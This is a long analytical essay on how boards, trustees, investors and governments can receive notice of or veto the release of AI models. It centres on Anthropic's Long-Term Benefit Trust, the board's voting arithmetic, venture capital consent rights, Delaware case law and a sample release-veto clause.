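Notice rules can be broader than approval rules because management only has to send the board a short memo, while a product that needs approval has to wait for it. However, directors who receive a memo about every small update may stop reading them. A monthly list of planned launches, with details only for those that testers had doubts about, would probably be more useful than a separate notice for each.

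### What Anthropic must tell its trustees

Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share of a special class, Class T, before it takes certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the charter as it stood in September 2026: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An earlier version reportedly gave the trust five days' notice before a transfer of half the voting power. The November 2026 stock offering brought new classes of stock and a new charter, so the list of actions and the notice periods may have changed.

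A transfer of a model probably means handing over its weights, which Anthropic does not do in an ordinary launch on its own service. If so, the charter would let the company launch its most dangerous model without notifying the trust, but would require notice before it sold or gave away the weights. The scope of the right depends on how the charter defines a transfer. A broad definition might also cover the models Anthropic offers through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, while a license to a foreign partner might fall outside a narrow one.

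The charter at least covers open-weight releases, where advance notice matters most because notice given after the weights are released is useless.

It is less clear what the trustees can do after a warning. loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust act through the directors it elects. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement supports this reading, because Class T stock carries no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Five days is long enough to telephone those directors, but it may not be long enough to find replacements if they refuse to act.

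Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, goes further and reports that the trust can block important decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. This could be shorthand for the trust's influence over the board, or for its vote on Risk Reports in which marginal risk plays a major role. It could also refer to a right in one of the trust's private agreements. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, according to loops. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examined an earlier charter, expected most of the company's and stockholders' power over the trust to come from the trust agreement. Without those documents, outsiders cannot be sure that the charter contains all of the trust's rights and the limits on them.

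### Safety reports and their timing

The trustees also receive information under Anthropic's safety policy, but the timing has become worse for individual launches. Version 2.2 required the safety reports on a notably more capable model to reach them before the company went ahead, but it set no minimum notice period, so the reports could arrive the evening before a launch.

Under version 3.4, the trustees hear about an ordinary Risk Report only after management has approved it. Because the reports can be six months apart and up to 30 days out of date, people could be using a model for about seven months before a report covered it. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model. The trustees can read it like anyone else, but the policy does not require Anthropic to send them a private copy before the launch.

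The current reports are probably better for judging the company's overall direction. A trustee who noticed the arguments growing weaker from one report to the next could raise this before a crisis. The old reports were more useful for stopping a particular launch.

The trust has a limited legal right to inspect the company's records. Delaware gives stockholders this right if they have a proper purpose, but since amendments in 2025 it has mostly covered formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. It usually wouldn't cover raw test results that never reached the directors. The trust agreement may give the trustees broader access.

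Anthropic's trustees also need time and expertise to interpret what they receive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October 2026: Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, global health executive Neil Buddy Shah and national security expert Richard Fontaine. Shah and Fontaine each run another organization. All four could judge whether management was being evasive, and Stubbs could probably judge much of the statistics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly wrote that the trust still looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Access to independent specialists would help the trustees more than longer reports would.

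### The limited rollout of Mythos

The trustees may have influenced at least one release. In April 2026 Anthropic released the first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a chosen group of organizations. The trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the rollout.

If the account is right, the trustees knew about the model early enough to affect the plan, and management listened to them even though they could not veto the launch. This fits Kahn's description of the trustees as advisers to the company's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

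However, the trustees' advice may not have changed the outcome. Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to keep a powerful hacking tool from the public while software companies fixed their products. If management was already leaning toward a limited rollout, the trustees only had to agree. A launch that management wanted and the trustees opposed would test their influence much better, but there is no public example of one.

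The trustees probably also helped their case by asking for a limited rollout rather than an indefinite delay. Management can accept a limited rollout more easily because the company can still earn some revenue, show the model to important customers and learn how people use it. An adviser also gets another chance to object when the company decides whether to open the model to more people.

This kind of influence depends on management continuing to ask. Unlike most advisers, the trustees also elect most of the board. A chief executive has good reason to listen to people who can replace the directors, even when they are only giving an opinion. Axon's ethics board had no such power, and the company's chief executive disregarded its vote on Taser drones.

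### What makes notice useful

Notice is useful if it arrives before the decision becomes irreversible, contains enough information to judge the release, and reaches someone with the power to act on it. American merger law meets the same three conditions. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can demand more documents, which extends the wait, and can ask a court to block the deal. Notice alone can't stop a merger once the waiting period ends, but it gives the agencies a chance to act before the companies combine. Before the act, they often had to break up companies that had already combined their factories and staff.

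The examples from AI companies do less well.

| Notice | Was it early enough? | Did it contain enough to judge? | What else could the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to OpenAI's outside directors | No | No, Toner saw only screenshots | Withdraw the product or dismiss the chief executive |
| Transfer of a capable model, to Anthropic's trustees | Yes, if the period is long enough | Depends on what the notice must include | Elect and remove directors |
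| Safety reports under Anthropic's version 2.2 | Yes, but perhaps only just | Mostly, since they included staff's findings on the model | Elect and remove directors |
| Risk Reports under Anthropic's version 3.4 | Often not, for a particular launch | Mostly, since they include internal criticism | Elect and remove directors, or require an outside review |
| Mythos, to Anthropic's trustees | Apparently | Unknown | Elect and remove directors |
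| A change in control of OpenAI, to California's attorney general | Yes, 21 days | Yes, since he can demand more | Go to court |

OpenAI's directors had plenty of power in 2022 but were given no notice, while Anthropic's trustees have better information but less direct power. The attorney general has the strongest position in the table, but his 21 days' notice applies to changes in the company's structure, not to model releases.

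The conditions multiply one another, which the invented example from earlier can show. There, 10% of proposed releases were unsafe. Let *t* be the share of notices that arrive in time, *e* the share of those that the recipient examines properly, *d* the chance of detecting a fault, and *h* the share of objections that stop the launch. The share of proposals that end in an unsafe launch is then

0.1 × (1 − *t* × *e* × *d* × *h*).

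If every notice arrives on time, 80% of proposals are examined, the detection rate is 70% and half of all objections are heeded, unsafe launches are at 7.2%, the figure given earlier. If half the notices arrived too late, unsafe launches would rise to 8.6%. If every notice was on time and the recipient had enough power to make nine in ten objections succeed, they would fall to 5.0%. If any of the four terms is zero, the right has no effect.

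Early notice is worth more when the recipient has more power to stop a launch. Delivering the late half of notices on time prevents unsafe launches equal to 1.4% of all proposals if management heeds half of the objections, and 2.5% if it heeds nine in ten. A company that wants to improve its notice rules should look first at who receives the notices.

If Anthropic's trustees had doubts about a model, the obvious people to tell would be the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, who can raise the matter with the whole board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported in October that these were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, according to loops, who inferred this in Liddell's case. They would still need a majority of the board. In October one of the trust's four seats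 was vacant, which left six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

### How knowledge can leave its holder worse off

A trustee or director cannot ignore information they have no use for as easily as someone acting alone usually can, because other people will later ask what they knew and what they did about it.

Suppose a trustee receives a report of a serious risk, objects privately, and fails to persuade management. If the model then causes harm, the company can truthfully say that the trustees saw the report beforehand, and outsiders may infer that the trustees approved. The better known the trustee, the more reassurance the company gets from sending the report. For a director, a warning can also become evidence in a lawsuit, since a court will ask how the board responded to it.

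The trustee may also be less free to speak than an outsider. Companies usually share test results and launch plans in confidence, and a trustee who published them could break an agreement and would probably receive less information in future. An outside researcher who found a fault in a model could write about it the same day. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) does end with a commentary from the trustees, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. But a yearly commentary will usually come too late to affect a launch, even if the trustees are free to criticize particular models in it.

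Resignation is still possible and can be effective, as it was at Axon. It works best the first time, because the people who resign lose their access to information and management may choose more agreeable replacements. At Anthropic the remaining trustees choose new ones, which reduces that risk. But if only one trustee resigns, the public may not learn why. Trustees can also leave for reasons unrelated to a dispute. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn.

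These burdens can make people prefer not to know. A director who expects to lose any argument over a launch has little reason to ask for the test results, and a manager who worries about lawsuits may put less in writing. A notice right can therefore lead to shorter and vaguer reports, even though management always follows the rule.

A company can avoid much of this by giving the recipient of the notice a small power, such as the right to get a written answer before launch, call a board meeting, or have a dissent recorded and sent to every director. A short waiting period would be stronger. If any two outside directors could postpone a launch by seven days, management would still make the final decision, but only after hearing from them. A week's wait would have done OpenAI little harm in November 2022, when the company thought of ChatGPT as a research preview.

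## Can the power to appoint directors stand in for a veto?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general veto over releases, but it elects four of the company's seven directors, enough to stop a launch. The trustees would have to learn of the launch, agree that it was dangerous, and get a majority of the board to vote against it in time, whereas someone with a veto only has to say no.

### How the trustees hold office

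Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows people to set up to pursue a goal. Most private trusts instead manage property for particular people. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust explained in a 2023 account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its goal mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic pursue both profit and the development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

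Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose new ones by majority vote. Each term lasts a year because the designers wanted trustees to reassess one another often. According to Zinner, who read the final prospectus for the November stock offering, trustees can serve any number of terms, and they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint a new trustee. A trustee who repeatedly clashed with management could keep the seat as long as the other trustees approved.

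When Anthropic filed the prospectus, Shah chaired the trust and one of its five seats was still empty. Any three of the four trustees make a majority.

### How the trust gained a majority of the board

The trust elects directors through its Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. Under the original plan, the board had five directors, and the trust would elect one, then two, then three of them as time passed and the company raised more money. The board later grew to seven, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four.

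On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. That majority ended in May, when one of the four, the technology executive Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had not replaced him by early October. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he considered whether the trust really elects a majority.

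The offering changed who elects the other three directors. Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, and Class F is a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote.

| Seats | Who elected the directors before the offering | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
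| Two | Common stockholders | Class F and Class A | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| One | Investors with voting preferred stock | Class F and Class A | Yasmin Razavi |

The Amodeis were to keep their seats after the offering. Anthropic had not yet named the third director in this group when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

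### From a warning to a halted launch

The trustees first need to know that a launch is coming. Anthropic's charter and safety policy do not guarantee them notice of an ordinary launch. According to the trust's designers, a separate agreement lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. A trustee could therefore ask for the results of a test that a model had failed, but would first have to hear about the test from someone.

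Three trustees then have to agree to act, assuming the trust decides by majority, as it does when choosing new trustees. The same day, they can telephone the directors they elected, and persuasion may be enough. If one of the four refuses, the trust can remove that director. The legal step could be quick because the trust holds the only Class T share.

Removing a director does not stop the launch unless the trust has a replacement ready. Suppose three trust-elected directors want a halt and the fourth sides with the three directors the trust did not elect. The motion to halt fails four to three. If the trust removes the fourth director, the board splits three to three and the motion still fails. The trust needs a new director who has no conflict of interest and can study the evidence within days. By early October, the trust had gone more than four months without replacing Kreps.

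Someone also has to call a board meeting. Company bylaws usually let the chair or the chief executive do this, and many also let a set number of directors do it. Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board and her brother Dario is the chief executive. If both wanted the launch to go ahead, the trust's directors might have to call the meeting themselves.

If the motion passes, the board instructs management to hold the model back, and it can dismiss a chief executive who disobeys, but that threat can fail. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, although the employees and investors had no legal right to remove them. The trust's directors would also have legally secure seats,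 but that might not be enough if much of Anthropic's staff threatened to leave.

All this has to happen between the final tests and the launch, and that gap can be short. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Suppose the trustees need two days to read the evidence and agree, two more to speak to the directors, and another two to assemble the board. They could stop a launch that was a week away if they heard about it at once and nobody had to replace a director. A two-week gap, like the one Anthropic now leaves before it uses a new frontier model for its own research, would make it much easier to speak to the directors and assemble the board, but would probably still be too short to recruit a director.

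### Counting the votes

When all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors can halt a launch even if the other three oppose them, but only if all four vote together. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, its remaining three directors can only tie with the other three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie.

The effect of a tie depends on whether the board has to vote to stop a launch or to allow it. The table assumes the three directors the trust does not elect all want to launch.

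| Board | Votes for holding the model back | Votes for launching | If the board must vote to stop a launch | If a launch needs the board's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, and the trust's directors agree | 4 | 3 | The model stays back | The model stays back |
| Full, and one of the trust's directors disagrees | 3 | 4 | The model launches | The model launches |
| One trust seat vacant, with the tie-break | 3 | 3 | The model launches | The model launches |
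| One trust seat vacant, without the tie-break | 3 | 3 | The model launches | The model stays back |

The tie-break therefore makes no difference to an ordinary launch at Anthropic, because the board has to act to stop one and a tied motion fails anyway. It would matter if a release needed the board's approval, because Dario Amodei could then break a tie in favor of release. At present the board's approval is needed only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, and the trust must then approve separately, so he could not use the tie-break to override the trustees.

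According to loops, the chief executive could not break a tie on a matter in which he had a conflict of interest. Owning stock in the company would probably not count as a conflict, since every stockholder gains when the price rises, but the co-founders' holdings are large. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each holding was worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, though the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings.

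It is unclear whether the vacancy and the tie-break remained after the offering. Anthropic adopted a new charter, which may not have kept the tie-break, and the trust may have since filled Kreps's seat. If the seat is still empty, the trust's three directors need the vote of one of the Amodeis or the seventh director to stop a launch.

Leaving that seat vacant could make a halt much less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the four trust-elected directors independently has an 80% chance of supporting a halt, the seventh director has a 30% chance, and the Amodeis oppose it. With a full board, the motion passes 53% of the time. With one of the trust's seats vacant, it passes only if the other three trust-elected directors and the seventh director all support it, which happens 0.8³ × 0.3 = 15% of the time.

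Real directors discuss the evidence before they vote, so their votes are not independent. If the trust's directors always voted together, the motion would pass 80% of the time with a full board and 24% of the time with the vacancy. Whether the directors vote independently or together, the trustees would gain a great deal by filling the seat before a dispute arose.

### What the trust can ask of its directors

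The trustees can't tell the directors how to vote. A Delaware director owes duties to the company and its stockholders, not just to whoever appointed them. A director who voted to stop a launch only because the trustees wanted it stopped would not be exercising independent judgment. The trustees can present their evidence and explain their worries, but a director who honestly finds the risk acceptable should vote to launch.

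The trustees also cannot give orders to management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the registration statement, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A letter from all the trustees demanding a delay would have no legal force, though management might well comply.

The trust may not be completely free to choose directors either. According to loops, the voting agreement, which was unpublished as of early October, might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trust fully controls only three seats, one short of the majority it needs to stop a launch.

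### The founders' share

Seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company they own, the Founder LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the seven decides how to cast the share's votes. If no majority agrees, the votes follow the split among Class A holders. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute the share's 50.1%.

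This gives the founders control over three board seats but no vote on the other four. Neither they nor ordinary stockholders can dismiss the trust's directors for halting a launch. But if their own three directors stay united, the founders need to persuade only one of the trust's four to keep a launch on schedule, so the trust can halt it only if all four of its directors agree.

The founders' power could eventually end, but the trust's has no expiration date. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Founders can lose membership for reasons that include leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or dying. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have gone. That could take a long time, because each founder can name a confidential, ranked list of successors, and Ya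 Libnan reports that successors count toward the minimum.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers included what they called "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. A supermajority of stockholders (some share well above half) can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. According to a Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, investors could use such a supermajority to terminate the trust.

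Some reports have put the threshold for other stockholders to override the trust at 85%. In 2023 the designers gave no number but said the required share would rise over time, so the 85% figure may be out of date even if it was once correct. According to loops, the charter in force in September 2026 contained no such override, so the mechanism was presumably in the unpublished trust agreement.

Even if the 85% figure were confirmed, its effect would depend on whose shares count. If the threshold applied to the general vote after the offering, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all Class A votes. That would be difficult but not impossible, especially since they own some Class A stock themselves. If every share with a claim on profits counted, Amazon and Google could together block the change, because they owned about 28% of the company between them after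 the offering. But both hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one, so they might have no say at all.

Critics had worried that big investors would overrule the trust if it got in the way of profits. The stock offering has made this harder to do through the general vote, because outside investors can't reach even a bare majority without the founders. Critics now have more reason to worry about what the founders could do with support from others.

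The employees may be those people. Anthropic created Class E stock for staff other than the co-founders. According to its registration statement, the stock can vote only on certain matters and has no economic value. The company planned to use employees' votes to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

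If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and the trust would compete for the employees' support in a serious dispute. Many of Anthropic's staff care about safety, and some would know more about a model's faults than the trustees. But the founders are their managers, and a long delay could reduce the value of any shares the staff own. The staff might side with their chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, particularly if the trustees could not share the confidential test results behind their decision.

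The power to override the trustees can weaken them even if nobody uses it. They might let one questionable launch pass to avoid a fight in which they could lose their power over all later ones. The founders also have reason to avoid a fight, because they would badly damage their credibility if they abolished the trust soon after promising investors and the public that it would protect the company's mission.

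### Accountability without daily intervention

Anthropic describes the trustees' job as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership. The designers did not intend them to approve each product. The founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that investors would accept. Outsiders who could stop any launch might have deterred investors. By choosing directors, the trustees can influence the company's general course while leaving individual decisions to people who follow the business more closely.

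This arrangement has an advantage over a veto on releases because a board majority can deal with problems that arise long before a launch, such as careless testing, weak security or a dangerous model in internal use. It can stop a test, change the budget or replace the chief executive.

The power to appoint directors also works better against gradual problems than sudden ones. If Anthropic's safety work deteriorated over a year, the trustees could question the directors, replace those who were not doing enough, and wait for the new ones to learn the job. They would not have time to do this if a worrying test result arrived four days before a launch.

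Critics have argued that the trust may be powerless in practice. Without access to the trust agreement, outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could take its powers away. The designers said that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could go to court to enforce the trust, but these are the parties that a strict trust would most often inconvenience. Members of the public would have no right to enforce it in court, even if they thought the trustees had neglected their duty.

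There is also no public example of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting the founders to stop a release. The critics' main claim is therefore untested, and the trust may still have influence, because directors may take more care when they know it can replace them. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

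The long vacancy supports the critics more directly. The trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not use it for months, while Anthropic was preparing to sell stock and releasing increasingly capable models. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, but until they found one, they could not have counted on their own directors to stop anything.

The trust could partly make up for this by acting before a dispute arises. If it filled all four seats with people who wanted more control over releases, those directors could pass a resolution adopting Williams and Freund's suggested rule that the most capable models need the board's approval. A launch would then have to wait for a vote, even if the directors learned of it late. The trustees could ask candidates what they thought of the rule but could not make them promise to vote for it.

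The founders could not repeal the resolution through the board without the vote of at least one of the trust's directors. If the directors put the rule in the bylaws, the founders might be able to repeal it with their majority of the general vote. The charter would protect it better, but the founders would have to vote to put it there. A plain board resolution is therefore the easiest option for the trust's directors, and they need four votes to pass it.

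## What do investors' consent rights show about release vetoes?

Investors in private companies often have a right to stop particular decisions without winning a board vote, which Anthropic's trustees lack. A venture capital fund that buys a fifth of a young company can't outvote the founders, so it asks for a protective provision, a term that forbids the company to take listed actions without the investors' consent. Lawyers have drafted these provisions and fought over them in court for decades, which makes the provisions a good guide to how a similar right over AI releases might work.

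Lawyers usually call an investor's consent right a veto. DWF's *Investor consent rights in venture capital transactions*, for instance, says that investors typically give consent in writing, "functioning as a veto". Strictly, it is an approval right, because the company can't act until the investors agree.

### The American model charter

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture funds, publishes model documents for startups and their investors. The September 2023 edition of its model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, lists ten kinds of action that a company may not take without its investors' consent. These include merging or dissolving, changing the charter, issuing shares that rank equal to or above the investors' shares, paying dividends, borrowing more than a set amount and changing the size of the board.

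Nearly all of these actions affect the value of the investors' shares or the power they carry. Only issuing digital tokens, such as a cryptocurrency, resembles a product launch.

Consent normally comes from holders of an agreed percentage of the preferred stock, the class of shares that venture investors buy. For some actions, including issuing tokens, the company can instead get approval from its board, and the parties can require that the approval include the directors the preferred stockholders elected. The model document's notes describe this as a common compromise between an investor vote and ordinary board approval.

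An investor can generally refuse consent as a stockholder for its own financial reasons, but a director it chooses has the same duties to the company as any other director. Suppose a new product would make the company rich but ruin another business that the investor owns. The investor could refuse consent for that reason, but its director could not.

At an ordinary corporation, a director might struggle to justify blocking a profitable model that endangered only outsiders. A separate class of stockholders could block it without showing that the refusal was good for the company, but the same freedom would let a selfish stockholder block a safe model.

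An investor whose right is in the charter can also argue that a forbidden action is invalid, not just a breach of contract. A court may still let the action stand. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company issued promissory notes without the consent its charter required. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to cancel them because money could compensate the investor and cancellation might have bankrupted the company. NVCA therefore offers wording that makes any unapproved action void from the start, and notes that courts have since enforced similar wording without weighing the hardship.

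### Reserved matters in Britain

British investors usually put their consent rights in a shareholders' agreement, where the actions that need their consent are called reserved matters. The standard model is the BVCA's *Shareholders' Agreement*. The BVCA, now called UK Private Capital, designed it for a Series A round, typically a startup's first large investment from venture funds, according to its *Model Documents For Early Stage Investments*.

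The agreement has two lists of decisions that need consent. A set percentage of the investors must consent to changes in the company's shares, dividends, mergers and a sale of the business. The investors' director, or a set number of these directors if there are several, must consent to the annual budget, large purchases, high salaries, major lawsuits and anything "outside the ordinary course of the business". According to Ashfords' *Investor consents*, a director with such a veto exercises it as part of their duties on the board.

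Launching a new model is in the ordinary course of business for an AI developer, so neither list would normally cover it. Publishing the weights of a model that the company had previously only sold access to might need the investors' approval. Their approval is required for dealings in the company's intellectual property outside the ordinary course, and giving away its most valuable software arguably qualifies. The investors could then block the kind of release that is hardest to reverse, even though the drafters only meant to protect an asset.

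The British model also addresses some practical problems that a release veto would face. If the investor director's seat is empty, or the director declares a conflict of interest, the decision passes to the investors. Directors get at least five business days' notice of a board meeting, with an agenda and papers, and the board can't deal with anything else without the investor director's consent. But an investor can't sue over a breach unless the agreed majority of investors consents.

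### Anthropic's unpublished list

Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter contained a right of this type. According to loops, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors with voting preferred stock. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four. The trust's directors would therefore have needed a fifth vote, or the approval of the investors' director, for any of these decisions.

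The list was in an investors' rights agreement that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered releases. It probably did not, since such lists usually concern money, shares and senior staff. But it could still have affected releases if, for example, it included dismissing the chief executive. The trust's four directors could not then have used the threat of dismissal on their own to enforce a halt.

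The arrangement may also have been open to legal challenge. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a charter can depend on outside facts but cannot incorporate a private agreement by reference. The court reasoned that incorporating one would undermine the charter's public nature and the formal procedure for amending it.

The 61% rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026. loops found that the charter still gave the investors' director only one special power, which concerned protection against dilution when the company issued certain new shares. The unpublished agreement probably gave the director other powers.

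### How closely courts read the words

Courts enforce investors' consent rights as written. Business Law Today advises drafters that they must state the special rights of preferred stock clearly, because courts will not presume or imply them.

Two Delaware cases show how much the wording of a consent right can matter. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), a company planned to merge into its own shell subsidiary, which would have turned its preferred stock into common stock and eliminated the charter containing the preferred stockholders' special rights. That charter required two-thirds of the preferred stockholders to consent to harmful changes in its terms "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave them a vote on the merger.

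In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), the credit card company Juniper Financial used a merger with a new subsidiary to create shares that ranked above its investors' existing shares. The charter protected the investors against harmful changes to their rights but did not mention mergers, and the Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal. In a 2019 case that NVCA cites, another company avoided its protective provisions by placing a new holding company above itself and converting the preferred stock into the holding company's common stock.

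Management could get around a right to approve "the launch of a new model" just as easily, by calling the model an update or letting a partner launch it.

### When blocking becomes control

In *Basho Technologies* (2018), the Court of Chancery considered an investor that had used its consent rights to take over a company. Basho, which made database software, was running short of cash, and an investment firm called Georgetown had the right to block new financing. Georgetown used that right and other pressure to keep Basho from raising money elsewhere, until Basho had to accept Georgetown's offer. The deal gave Georgetown control of the board, and Basho later collapsed.

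The court held that Georgetown had effectively controlled Basho in the financing, and so owed it duties of fairness and had breached them. The court awarded more than $17 million in damages. An investor can normally refuse consent without taking on these duties, and the court did not object to consent rights themselves. But Georgetown went further and closed off Basho's other options until only Georgetown's remained.

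Under this rule, a safety body that refused one dangerous model would run little risk of owing duties to the company's stockholders. The risk would be greater if it refused every model until the company replaced its chief executive with someone the safety body had chosen. Those duties would be hard to reconcile with its job of protecting everyone else.

Amendments to Delaware law in 2025 reduced this risk. A holder without a majority of the votes now counts as a controlling stockholder only if it can elect most of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the business. A body with only a release veto would not qualify, but Anthropic's trust may well qualify already because it elects most of the board.

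### Can a contract take decisions away from the board?

The investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder, Ken Moelis, broad contractual rights around the time it went public in 2014. The bank needed his consent for 18 categories of corporate action, according to Zeberkiewicz (2024). It also had to recommend his candidates for the board. Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* reports that the Court of Chancery struck down several of these terms in 2024 because they conflicted with the board's legal authority to manage the company. The judge noted that the founder could have lawfully obtained much the same rights through a special share created under the charter.

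In response, the Delaware legislature added Section 122(18), which allows such contracts and took effect on August 1, 2024. According to Morris Nichols' *2024 Amendments to the DGCL & Delaware’s Alternative Entity Statutes*, the contracts cannot bind the board or individual directors, or penalize them for not complying, and a company can opt out of the section in its charter. Fried Frank expected some uncertainty to continue while courts interpreted the new section.

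*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the court reversed the *Moelis* ruling in January 2026. The court held that the stockholder had sued too late, almost ten years after the company signed the agreement. Delay can bar a claim only if the disputed terms were "voidable", meaning that the company could have ratified them, rather than "void". *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that terms are voidable if the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result.

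Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court reversed without deciding whether the founder's rights were valid or examining the substance of section 122(18).

A narrow veto over AI releases would take much less power from the board than Moelis's 18 categories did, and section 122(18) now supports it if the other party owns stock. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns stock in the for-profit company, so their planned contract could rely on that section. If the company's directors approved a launch that the safety committee had forbidden, the nonprofit could sue the company for breach, but it could not enforce the contract against the directors personally. A right in the charter would be safer, because it limits what the company can do.

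### The US Steel golden share

A golden share gives its owner a veto over certain company decisions, however small the owner's stake. Governments have usually taken one when privatizing a strategic business. Holland & Knight (2025) cites Britain's share in the defense company BAE Systems and France's in Thales, and notes that such shares are rare in the United States.

The US government took a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president appoint one independent director. According to the Butler Eagle, it also lets him block cuts in promised investment, a change of name or headquarters, the closing or idling of plants, moves of production or jobs abroad, and purchases of American competitors. Trump wrote in his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that national security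 depended on the company and its plants continuing to operate.

The golden share is closer to a release veto than an ordinary investor's right is, because its holder is supposed to protect the public and doesn't need a financial stake. The government also used it quickly. In September 2025 President Trump reportedly used it to stop the shutdown of a plant in Granite City, Illinois (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). The company had reportedly planned to stop processing steel there but keep paying the workers, so it could have argued that the plant wasn't really "idle". That argument was harder to make because the list of actions needing consent covered idling as well as closing.

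The case also shows the weakness of giving a politician a public veto. Saving jobs in Illinois is popular whether or not it makes the country safer, and keeping US Steel's name seems to have little to do with national security. If a president had a similar share in an AI company, he could hold up a model's release because the model criticized him. An independent body would be less open to this temptation, though voters could not remove its members.

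### A sample clause

NVCA's ban on issuing tokens without consent is a useful starting point because it covers something a company makes and distributes. A version for AI models might look like this.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company shall not, directly or through a subsidiary, partner or buyer, let anyone outside the team that built a covered model use it, or give anyone its weights, without the holder's written consent. A covered model is one trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, or derived from such a model. |
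| Holder | The owner of the single Class S share, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company or its competitors. The share pays no dividend, and the trust cannot sell or convert it. |
| Information due | At least 14 days before the planned release, the company shall send the holder all results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including failed and unfinished tests, a description of the safeguards, and any written objections from staff. |
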